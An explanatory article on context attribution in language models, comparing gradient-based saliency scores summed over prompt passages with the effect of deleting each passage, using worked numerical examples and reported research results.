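# Gradient saliency summed over passages compared with deleting the passage

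## What it means for an answer to depend on a passage

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a prompt a language model's answer depended on. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The prompt is often long. For example, a search assistant collects web pages, and a legal tool loads a contract and its annexes. The model writes one answer from all of this text, so anyone who wants to check the answer, or to catch a malicious instruction planted in one of the pages, needs to know which parts influenced it.

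The direct way to test whether an answer depends on a passage is to delete the passage and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. Gradient saliency takes less computation. It computes how sensitive the answer's probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word, and these sensitivities are then added up over the passage. People use this sum as a stand-in for deletion, but it isn't obvious that they should, since sensitivity to a tiny change and the effect of a removal are different quantities.

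A passage is a contiguous piece of text that gets a single score, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a document or a worked example. Some papers use the term "source" instead.

### A question and five passages

Take an invented case. A model reads these five passages, and then the question "When did the Harwick lighthouse close?"

1. Masons built the Harwick lighthouse in 1871 from local granite.
2. The lighthouse closed in 1954, after a new beacon went up on the headland.
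3. Harwick's boats land mostly herring and mackerel.
4. Ada Morrow, the last keeper, moved inland when the light went out.
5. A ferry leaves Harwick for the islands twice a day.

The model replies "It closed in 1954". It writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; suppose each of these four words is one token. Before writing each token, the model computes its probability given the prompt and the reply so far. Suppose these probabilities are 0.90 for "It", 0.95 for "closed", 0.98 for "in" and 0.95 for "1954". The probability of the whole reply is their product, about 0.80. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave context attribution its name, defines the probability of a response as this product.

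An experimenter can get such numbers without having the model write anything new. One run of the model (a forward pass) on a prompt with a response already attached gives the probability of every token in that response. The experimenter can therefore keep the response "It closed in 1954" fixed, change the prompt, and measure how probable the response would have been, even if the new prompt would have led the model to write something else.

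Researchers nearly always work with the logarithm of the probability, partly for convenience. A response of three hundred tokens has a very small probability, and logarithms turn the long product of token probabilities into a sum of manageable numbers. The better reason is that a difference between two log-probabilities measures a ratio. With natural logarithms, a fall of about 0.69 means the response became half as likely, whether its probability went from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004.

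The deletion effect of passage i, which many papers call its leave-one-out score, is then

deletion effect of i = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without passage i).

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use this formula as the target that cheaper methods should hit. For the lighthouse, with made-up but plausible numbers:

| Passage deleted | Probability of the reply | Log-probability | Deletion effect |
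|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | −0.23 | |
| 1 (built in 1871) | 0.83 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| 2 (closed in 1954) | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.68 |
| 3 (herring) | 0.79 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| 4 (Ada Morrow) | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| 5 (ferry) | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.00 |

Removing passage 2 makes the reply about forty times less likely, and almost all of that drop comes from the token "1954". The model can still predict that the reply starts with "It closed in", but not the year. Passage 1 has a slightly negative effect, because it contains a competing date and removing it makes the right answer a little more likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a passage relevant if removing it changes the response's probability by a factor of two or more. By that definition, only passage 2 is relevant here.

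Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a real experiment of this kind in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. They gave a small Llama model twelve short news items and asked what colour a certain ceramic coating turns when heated. Item seven contained the answer, blue. They had the model write a reply once, kept that reply fixed, and used the sum of its token log-probabilities as the quantity to explain. Suppressing item seven lowered this sum more than suppressing any other item.

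Often only one statement in a longer response needs explaining. Suppose the model had added a second sentence, so that its response was "It closed in 1954. The last keeper was Ada Morrow." To score the second sentence, Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the probability of its tokens given the prompt and the first sentence. Deleting passage 4 might lower the second sentence's log-probability by 11 units, whereas deleting passage 2 lowers the first sentence's by 3.68, because the keeper's name is harder to guess than the year. Scores for separate statements add up to the score for the whole response, since the log-probabilities do. If a third sentence repeated the year, deleting passage 2 would probably change that sentence's log-probability little, because the model could copy "1954" from its own first sentence.

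### Causing an answer and supporting it

The deletion effect measures a passage's causal influence on the answer, which is easily confused with whether the passage supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these two notions in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source repeats, paraphrases or logically implies the statement, while a contributive source caused the model to produce it. They were considering training data, where the causal comparison is with a model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to prompts, where the comparison only requires leaving out the passage and running the model again.

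Support is a relation between two texts. If another model gave the same reply about the lighthouse, passage 2 would support it just as well, but the effects of deleting passages could be quite different.

Support and causal dependence can each occur without the other. If the model had confused the dates and replied "It closed in 1871", no passage would support the reply, yet deleting passage 1 would presumably make it much less likely. The causal question is the useful one here because it leads to the sentence the model misread.

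A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a prompt with a correct note about a function in pandas, a programming library. The model may well have learned the fact in training, in which case deleting the note changes nothing and the note scores near zero. They count this as a failure, since a reader who wants to verify the answer loses good evidence. On the causal reading the score is right, because the response did not depend on the note. But their complaint does hold against treating a score near zero as proof that a passage is irrelevant, when the model may already have known what was in it.

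A model's own citations don't settle the causal question either. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested Command R+, which was trained to cite the documents it reads. They took short statements that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of other documents, and asked again. When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. When it was a document that the model had judged relevant but had never cited, the share rose to 57%. A bare name at the end of a page adds no useful information, so the citations seem to follow matching words at least some of the time. The 57% comes from planted documents in the most favourable condition, so it doesn't estimate the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The experiment also didn't measure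 the effects of deleting documents.

### Embeddings and slopes

To calculate with text, a model first replaces each token with a token embedding, a list of numbers (usually thousands) that it learned in training. It computes the log-probability of the response from these numbers, so the log-probability has a slope with respect to each one. For example, if raising one number in the embedding of "1954" by 0.001 raises the log-probability by 0.002, the slope for that number is about 2. The gradient is the collection of these slopes, one for every number in every embedding.

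*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the gradient as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. The gradient has several thousand values per token, so researchers reduce them to one score, for instance by taking the gradient's norm or its dot product with the token's embedding. They then combine the token scores into a score for the passage.

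A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and deleting a whole sentence is a large one. Liaw and colleagues put gradients and deletion on one scale by giving each passage a weight that runs from 0, where the passage is fully present, to 1, where it is completely hidden from the model. Plotting the log-probability of the response against this weight gives a curve. Deletion measures how far the curve drops between 0 and 1, and the gradient is the curve's slope at 0. This slope is taken with respect to the weight, but it is closely related to the slope with respect to the embeddings. If the curve were a straight line, the slope would predict the drop exactly. It generally isn't, and Liaw and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the slope can underestimate the effect of deletion.

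### What each method costs

The reason to use gradients is that deletion takes a lot of computation when there are many passages. It needs one forward pass for the full prompt and one more for each passage, which makes only six for the lighthouse example. But in the tests by Liu and colleagues, the questions from HotpotQA, a standard set that requires combining facts from several articles, came with about 41 sentences each, and the main model had 70 billion parameters. Each deletion pass also processes nearly the whole prompt, so with passages of equal length, the total work grows roughly as the square of their number.

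Estimating the n slopes that make up a gradient by nudging one input at a time takes n + 1 evaluations of the function. Backpropagation, which works backwards through the calculation from the output to the inputs, computes all n slopes exactly, using a fixed multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, however large n is. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) gives the English name for this result as the cheap gradient principle. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below six, and typically at two to three.

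According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a language model's backward pass takes twice the arithmetic of its forward pass, because training needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. These two sets of gradients take equal amounts of arithmetic, according to the count in *TESSERA v2* (2026). Attribution uses only the input gradients, so software that skips the weight gradients can compute every embedding's gradient with about the arithmetic of two forward passes. Deletion takes 42 forward passes for a typical HotpotQA question.

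Gradients are also faster in measured time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports 0.63 seconds per film review for plain gradients on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing, which runs the model repeatedly with altered tokens. Value Zeroing works token by token, so deletion with a few dozen passages would take less time than that.

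Several factors narrow the gap in compute between gradient saliency and deletion. The backward pass has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass in memory, which is a problem with long prompts. Each backward pass also explains only one number, so a response with ten statements to explain separately needs ten backward passes, whereas each deletion pass yields the log-probabilities of all ten. Deletion can also be made faster. A model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for everything before the deleted passage can be reused. Liu and colleagues found that this saves half the arithmetic in theory and gives a speedup of about 1.6 times in practice. Liaw and colleagues prove that, if the model's response to masking is smooth enough, the number of runs needed to estimate all the deletion effects depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the length of the prompt. Still,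 for a long prompt and one response, gradient saliency needs two passes and deletion needs dozens, which is the reason for comparing the methods.

### Three ways to grade a cheap score

Any cheap score needs a test against actual removals, and three measures do most of this work.

The top-k log-probability drop is how far the log-probability of the response falls when the k passages that a method scores highest are deleted together. A bigger drop is better. With k = 1, a method that ranks passage 2 first scores 3.68, and one that ranks the Ada Morrow passage first scores 0.13. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use k values of 1, 3 and 5. They point out that, by construction, no method can beat the deletion effect when k = 1, but that this isn't guaranteed when several passages are deleted together.

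The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, asks for more than a good top of the list. It comes from *TRAK* (2023), a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. In the version for prompts, one deletes random sets of passages and records the probability of the response each time. The method's prediction for each trial is the sum of its scores for the passages that remain. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results, meaning the correlation between their rank orders: 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Suppose three trials keep passages {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3} and {1, 4, 5}. The deletion effects in the table predict 3.77, 3.69 and 0.09. If the measured probabilities fall in that order, the score is 1; if the top two trade places, it drops to 0.5. (Real tests use many more trials.)

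Liu and colleagues first compute the exact deletion effects and use a statistical outlier test to find the few passages with unusually large effects. They then use mean average precision (mAP), a measure from search engines, to check how near the top of its list the method that uses less compute places those passages. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* defines average precision by taking, at each relevant item in the ranking, the fraction of items so far that are relevant, and averaging those fractions. If a question has two outlier passages and the method ranks them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all questions.

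Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the top-k drop, the LDS or mAP, so a gradient score can do well on all three without predicting the size of any deletion effect. All three also treat the effect of removing a passage as the ground truth. Trinh and colleagues object to this for the top-k drop and the LDS, and the objection also applies to mAP because its list of correct passages comes from deletion.

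## Gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients

Most papers that use gradients score each token by its gradient norm, by gradient times input or by integrated gradients. Only gradient times input directly estimates the effect of a deletion.

Here f is the log-probability of the fixed response, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, a vector with one slope per embedding dimension. Some papers differentiate the probability p instead of its logarithm. For the gradient norm and gradient times input, this doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a prompt, because the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, and p is the same for every token. It can change the ranking for integrated gradients, which uses slopes at several inputs with different probabilities.

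To keep the arithmetic small, suppose embeddings have only two entries, and the gradient at some token is (3, −4).

### The gradient norm

The gradient norm is the size of this list of slopes. It measures how sensitive the response is to a tiny change in the token's embedding in the most effective direction. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7, and the L2 norm is the length of the vector, √(9 + 16) = 5. If the embedding moves a distance of 0.01 in the most effective direction, f changes by about 0.05, which is 0.01 times the L2 norm. If each entry may move by up to 0.01, f can change by about 0.07, which is 0.01 times the L1 norm.

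The norm has no sign, because moving the embedding the opposite way changes f by the same amount in the other direction. In the lighthouse example, the token "1871" in passage 1 could have a large norm even though the passage makes the reply slightly less likely. The token's own embedding affects the norm only through the slopes, so the norm doesn't estimate the effect of removing the token.

The idea came from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. Near any image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the slopes of that function can be used in place of the weights. They looked for the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", and credited an earlier paper on Bayesian classification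 with a similar technique.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the method to word embeddings in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", and the gradients were large only in the second clause. Yet the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative. It classified the second clause on its own as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause to classify the whole sentence. They concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation that may not be adequate for highly nonlinear cases.

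### Gradient times input

Gradient times input follows from asking what the slope predicts if the token's embedding shrinks all the way to zero. For a small shift d in the embedding of token i, with all other tokens fixed,

f(xᵢ + d) ≈ f(xᵢ) + gᵢ · d

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Setting d = −xᵢ takes the embedding to zero:

f(xᵢ set to 0) ≈ f(xᵢ) − gᵢ · xᵢ

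Rearranging gives

f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ set to 0) ≈ gᵢ · xᵢ

The right-hand side is gradient times input, and the left-hand side is the effect of deleting the token, if "deleting" means replacing its embedding with a vector of zeros. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the score this way. The weak point is the substitution d = −xᵢ, because this shift is as long as the embedding itself.

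If the gradient is again (3, −4) and the token's embedding is (0.2, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which predicts that zeroing the token would make the response about 18% less likely. If the embedding is (0.1, 0.2), the score is −0.5, so zeroing the token should make the response more likely. If the embedding is (0.4, 0.3), the score is zero because the embedding is at right angles to the gradient. The gradient's L2 norm is 5 in all three cases.

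Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, had derived the same product in a different way. Their network looked up each word's embedding by multiplying a table of embeddings by an indicator vector, with a 1 for the word that is present and 0 for all others. The slope with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. So if a factor c scales the embedding, with c = 1 for the real token and c = 0 for none, gradient times input is the slope of f at c = 1.

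Their network also built an embedding for each sentence, so the same formula gave sentence scores directly. They used these scores to shorten film reviews, then tested whether a separate, simpler classifier could still tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier was 82.8% accurate when up to a fifth of the sentences were kept, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% when the sentences were chosen at random. This is good evidence that the selected sentences conveyed the reviews' sentiment, but it doesn't show how much the original network's output depended on each one. Today's language models have no separate embedding for each sentence in the prompt, so users have to add up token scores, which introduces other problems.

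Denil and colleagues took the absolute value of the product, which discards the sign. Later papers do this too, sometimes without saying so. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, complain that most of the literature doesn't distinguish signed scores from absolute ones, and that readers often have to check the code to find out which was used. The distinction matters a lot when comparing these scores with deletion, because deletion effects have signs.

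Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They criticised the 2015 saliency paper, which two of them had co-written, for assuming that the model's score is a linear combination of its inputs.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with an average of slopes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input x′ to stand for the absence of information, often all zeros, and draw a straight line from the baseline to the real input x. The score of input i is

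IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here xᵢ is one entry of one embedding, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. With a baseline of zeros, for example, α = 0.5 halves every embedding in the prompt. All the embeddings change together as α increases, and each entry's score is its total change from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient with respect to that entry along the path.

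No one can compute this integral exactly for a language model, so in practice one takes m evenly spaced points and averages their gradients:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With m = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the formula uses only the gradient at the real input, so it reduces to gradient times input. For f(a) = a² at a = 1 with baseline 0, extra steps bring the score closer to its exact value of 1. One step gives 2, five give 1.2, twenty give 1.05 and a hundred give 1.01.

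Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. Twenty steps take about as much arithmetic as 40 forward passes, nearly the 42 that deletion needs for a typical HotpotQA question. With a few dozen passages, integrated gradients therefore takes roughly as much compute as the deletion measurement it is supposed to replace. It still takes less when there are many more passages or when every token needs a score.

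The main attraction of integrated gradients is completeness, meaning that the scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof. Let h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the value of f along the line from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule, h′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the total of the integrated gradients. The function has to be smooth enough along the line, but it can have isolated kinks.

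Completeness makes each score a contribution to part of the change in output, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. It also provides a check. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x′) and taking more steps if the two don't match. Gradient times input has no such check, since its scores generally don't add up to the change in output.

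An input with the same value in the baseline and the prompt gets a score of zero, because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is zero. The baseline can therefore keep the question and blank out only the passages. The passage scores then add up to the log-probability with all passages minus the log-probability with none.

### When the scores agree

Suppose the output is f = 3a + 2b, with a = 1 and b = 4, so f = 11. The slope is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b everywhere.

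- Gradient times input is 3 × 1 = 3 for a and 2 × 4 = 8 for b.
- Integrated gradients from zero averages slopes that never change, so it also gives 3 and 8.
- Setting a to zero lowers f from 11 to 8, and setting b to zero lowers it from 11 to 3, so the deletion effects are 3 and 8 as well.

The scores add up to 11, which is also the fall when both inputs go to zero. Since everything agrees here, any disagreement between these three scores must come from a departure from linearity or from a different notion of absence. The second source needs no curvature at all. If b = 1 counted as "absent" instead of b = 0, removing b would lower f by 6, while gradient times input would still be 8. (Integrated gradients with a baseline of b = 1 would also give 6.)

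The gradient norm disagrees with deletion even in this simple case. It is 3 for a and 2 for b, which is the wrong order. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments. Over ten years, each dollar in the first grows to $1.05 and each dollar in the second grows to $10. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second gets back $105,000 and $10,000. The second has the steeper slope, so the next dollar should go there, but the first contributed more to the total. They call the slope a local attribution and the contribution a global one. Deletion is a global measure, so a user who ranks passages by gradient norm is assuming that tokens with steep slopes also make large contributions.

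Ancona and colleagues also show how closely deletion resembles the gradient scores. For a single number xᵢ, with deletion again meaning a value of zero,

f(x) − f(xᵢ set to 0) = xᵢ × (average slope as xᵢ alone goes from 0 to its real value)

Gradient times input uses the slope at the real input, while integrated gradients uses the average slope as all inputs increase together from the baseline. Deletion uses the average slope as one input increases and the rest of the prompt stays intact. When slopes vary, these averages can differ, and adding integration steps won't make integrated gradients converge on the deletion effect.

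### How the total is divided

Four small functions illustrate the consequences. Each is evaluated at a = b = 1 with a baseline of zero, and each pair gives the scores of a and b.

| Function | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Deletion effects | Fall when both go to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 5 |
| a² + b | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| ab | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | 1 |
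| a + b − ab | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 | 1 |

The output of a² + b curves as a changes, but a and b don't interact. Only gradient times input is wrong here, because the slope at a = 1 is steeper than the average slope. The output of ab needs both inputs, so removing either one reduces it to zero, and the deletion effects add up to 2 although the output was only 1. In a + b − ab either input is enough by itself, so each deletion effect is zero although removing both lowers the output by 1.

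Deletion effects need not add up to the effect of deleting all the passages at once, because each is measured by deleting one passage from the full prompt. The effects in the lighthouse table sum to 3.78, but deleting all five passages together might lower the log-probability by a different amount, such as 4.6. In that case, integrated gradients with a baseline of no passages would give the five passages scores that sum to exactly 4.6.

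Removing passages one after another, without putting any back, makes the effects of the deletions add up to the total change, but each passage's share then depends on the order of removal. If the output is the product ab, the whole change is attributed to whichever input is removed first. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, averages the shares over every possible order. Integrated gradients corresponds to another method from economics, the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing the cost of a joint project. Each participant pays their demand multiplied by its average marginal cost as everyone's demand grows in proportion from zero.

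These rules can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(a, b), the smaller of two numbers, with a = 1 and b = 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to a, since a is the smaller number all along the line. Shapley–Shubik gives each input one half, and their paper calls the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Deletion gives each input 1. The paper also proves that, among methods that integrate slopes along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line to other paths, but it doesn't show whether the scores match deletion effects.

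Ancona and colleagues prove that no choice of formula removes the problem in general. They show that, for all the methods they study, the scores of every group of inputs add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model is linear. This is because one number per input can't also record how inputs act together. In their experiments, all the methods agreed on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, which was close to linear because each word contributed almost independently of its context. That is hardly true of a language model answering a question from several documents.

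### Why one answer and not another

All of these scores can also explain a preference between two outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, replace the output for the token the model wrote, called the target, with the difference between that output and the output for an alternative, called the foil. With log-probabilities, the function to explain becomes

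f = log p(target) − log p(foil)

and everything else stays the same. The contrastive gradient norm is the norm of the gradient of this difference. Contrastive gradient times input is the target's score minus the foil's score, and the contrastive deletion effect is likewise one deletion effect minus the other.

This can change the result considerably. In the lighthouse example, deleting passage 1, which contains the date 1871, raises the probability of "1954" from 0.95 to about 0.99, a deletion effect of only −0.04. If the deletion also lowers the probability of "1871" from 0.03 to 0.0001, the contrastive deletion effect is about −5.7, because passage 1 makes "1871" much more likely while barely affecting the probability of "1954".

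Yin and Neubig developed the method because ordinary scores mix several reasons for a prediction. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input attributes most of the prediction to "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". With their method, "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when the foil is "walking".

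They tested contrastive scores on GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, using pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule identifies the word that should decide the prediction. Contrastive scores picked out that word better overall, while ordinary scores didn't always beat random numbers. The improvement was usually larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction, which is encouraging for long prompts. But the standard was a grammatical rule, and a model may not follow the rule a linguist would expect.

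In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) use contrastive scores on prompts made of worked examples. Their foil is the answer a competing rule would give, so the scores concern the model's choice between two rules.

The same approach works for whole responses. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applied integrated gradients, with only five steps, to the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one. The researchers removed the tokens with the most extreme scores, testing two models on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Removing the most negative tokens strengthened the preference, and removing the most positive ones weakened it. The signs were therefore right for the extreme tokens, even with so few steps, but this doesn't show that the sizes of the scores were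 accurate.

A contrastive score depends on the foil. A date or a choice between two labels often has an obvious foil, but a response of several paragraphs has countless possible ones, and choosing a different foil can change which passages appear to matter.

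## From token scores to a passage score

Gradient methods score tokens, so scoring a passage requires combining the scores of its tokens. Deleting the passage gives one score for the whole passage, whatever its length. Adding up the effects of deleting single tokens would count an effect twice when it depends on two tokens together, since deleting either one removes it. Deletion does require deciding where each passage begins and ends, but Liu and colleagues found that the effects of deleting a paragraph's sentences nearly add up to the effect of deleting the paragraph.

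With gradients, the rule for combining token scores into a passage score can change which passage ranks first, even if the token scores stay the same. There is no standard rule. For attention weights, which set how much information each token passes to later ones, Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both sum over a passage's tokens. The simplest baseline in *AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on tracing planted text, averages over them instead, with suboptimal results.

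### What each rule assumes

The signed sum has the best justification, at least for gradient times input. If one factor c scales all the embeddings in a passage, and not just one token's, the slope of f at c = 1 (the real passage) is

Σ gᵢ · xᵢ, summed over the tokens i in the passage.

The passage score is the sum of the tokens' gradient-times-input scores. This sum equals the first-order estimate of how far f falls when the whole passage is scaled to zero as a single unit.

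For integrated gradients, the signed sum is useful because it preserves completeness. If the token scores add up to the total change in output, so do the passage sums. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which uses SHAP to estimate Shapley–Shubik shares, gives a similar reason for summing word-fragment scores into word scores.

Summing absolute values counts both tokens that raise the answer's probability and tokens that lower it toward the passage's importance, without letting them offset each other. Taking the mean scores a passage by its average token, regardless of length. Taking the maximum scores it by its strongest token alone. None of these three methods estimates the effect of removing the passage.

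### Norms of tokens and norms of passages

With gradient norms, a passage's score can be either the sum of its tokens' norms or a single norm over all the gradient entries in the passage. Suppose a passage has two tokens, with gradients (3, −4) and (0, 12).

- The L1 norms of the tokens are 7 and 12, which add up to 19. The L1 norm of all four slopes together is 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19.
- The L2 norms of the tokens are 5 and 12, which add up to 17. The L2 norm of all four slopes together is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13.

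The L1 norms of the tokens add up exactly to the L1 norm of the passage, because both calculations sum the same absolute values. For L2 norms, the squares add up instead, so a passage of two tokens with norms 5 and 12 has a norm of 13, since 5² + 12² = 13². When the slopes form a table with one row per token, the L2 norm over the whole passage is called the Frobenius norm.

The figures 17 and 13 apply to different changes to the passage. If every token's embedding can move by a small distance ε, f can change by about 17ε. If ε is instead the total distance for the whole passage, f can change by only about 13ε.

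The choice between summing the token norms and taking the Frobenius norm affects how the passage score depends on length. If all m tokens have the same L2 norm g, the sum is m × g and the Frobenius norm is √m × g. Going from 10 tokens to 400 therefore multiplies the sum by 40 and the Frobenius norm by about 6.3.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the L1 norm over a passage's token embeddings, and Liu and colleagues use the Frobenius norm. Both call their baseline "gradient norm", but the L1 norm grows roughly in proportion to passage length and the Frobenius norm roughly with its square root, so the two scores aren't quite the same. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the L2 norm and found it slightly less effective than L1, but their passages were sentences, which vary less in length than documents do.

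### Long passages and short ones

Gradient norms are rarely zero, even for tokens that don't matter, so their sum can be large in a long passage. If a decisive passage has 10 tokens that score 0.10 each and an irrelevant passage has 400 tokens that score 0.005 each, the sums are 1.0 and 2.0, and the irrelevant passage ranks first.

The mean ranks these two passages correctly but fails for a long passage with one decisive token. The table adds such a passage (C) and a short irrelevant one (D). If the token scores are L2 norms, the last column is the Frobenius norm.

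| Passage | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, decisive: 10 tokens at 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| B, irrelevant: 400 tokens at 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| C, decisive: 1 token at 2.0, 399 at 0.005 | 4.0 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D, irrelevant: 10 tokens at 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The mean ranks C below D, even though C contains the highest-scoring token. It would also score a contract too low if only one date, on the fourth page, were decisive.

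The last two rules get all four passages right, but each fails on other passages. A decisive passage of 100 tokens at 0.015 each has a maximum of 0.015, which is below D. An irrelevant document of 5,000 tokens at 0.005 each has a root of summed squares of 0.35, which is above A.

The sum is misleading when the small scores are a background level that every token has, whatever its role. If they were exact contributions to the answer, B's score of 2.0 would be correct, since many small contributions can outweigh a few larger ones.

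In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging dilutes the evidence in a related task, tracing a model's answer to the training documents it learned from. They trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one, and they used gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its embeddings. In one test with 50 documents per fact, averaging over all the tokens in a document put only 1% of the right documents in the top 50. Averaging over each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%. With gradients from a different loss function, the same change raised the figure from 35% to 100%.

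The gain was much smaller on an older benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, where the test was how much factual accuracy the model lost when retrained without the top-ranked documents. With the new loss function, using ten tokens rather than all of them changed the drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points in either direction. The benefit probably depends on how concentrated the evidence is. Yu and colleagues point out that in real cases users have no known answers to help them choose the number of tokens.

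### Noise and cancellation

Signed scores add up more slowly with passage length than unsigned ones because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the token scores in an irrelevant passage are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01, their variances add, so the sum of m scores has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √m. That is about 0.03 for 10 tokens and 0.20 for 400.

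The absolute values of the scores average about 0.008, so their sum grows in proportion to length, from 0.08 for 10 tokens to 3.2 for 400. A passage 40 times as long therefore has about 6 times as much noise in its signed sum and 40 times as much in its unsigned sum.

The mean has the opposite bias, with short passages tending to fill both the top and the bottom of the ranking by chance alone. This is because the standard deviation of the mean signed score is about 0.003 for 10 tokens but 0.0005 for 400. The maximum is less sensitive to length, averaging about 0.015 for 10 tokens and 0.030 for 400.

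In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, which would make the signed sum grow faster than the square root of length. If the scores of irrelevant tokens average slightly above or below zero, that average also contributes an amount proportional to length.

Signed sums can also cancel scores that aren't noise. In the lighthouse example, suppose "closed" and "1954" in passage 2 score 0.9 and 2.6, "beacon" and "headland" score −1.7 and −1.5, and the other tokens score zero. The signed sum is 0.3, and the sum of absolute values is 6.7.

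Cancellation can be correct. If the output is f = 3a − 3b, with a = b = 1, removing both inputs leaves the output at zero, so the signed sum of zero is right and the sum of absolute values, 6, is wrong. For passage 2 the deletion effect is 3.68, so a sum of 0.3 is badly wrong, but the error comes from the token scores, not from adding them. Taking absolute values would move passage 2 up the ranking, but it would also raise any passage whose parts really offset each other.

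The same choice comes up within each token, because gradient times input sums one signed product per embedding dimension. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the L2 norm of these products with their signed mean, which ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. They used models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and checked whether matching words got similar scores in English and in a translation. The average rank correlation was 0.06 for the signed mean and 0.72 for the L2 norm.

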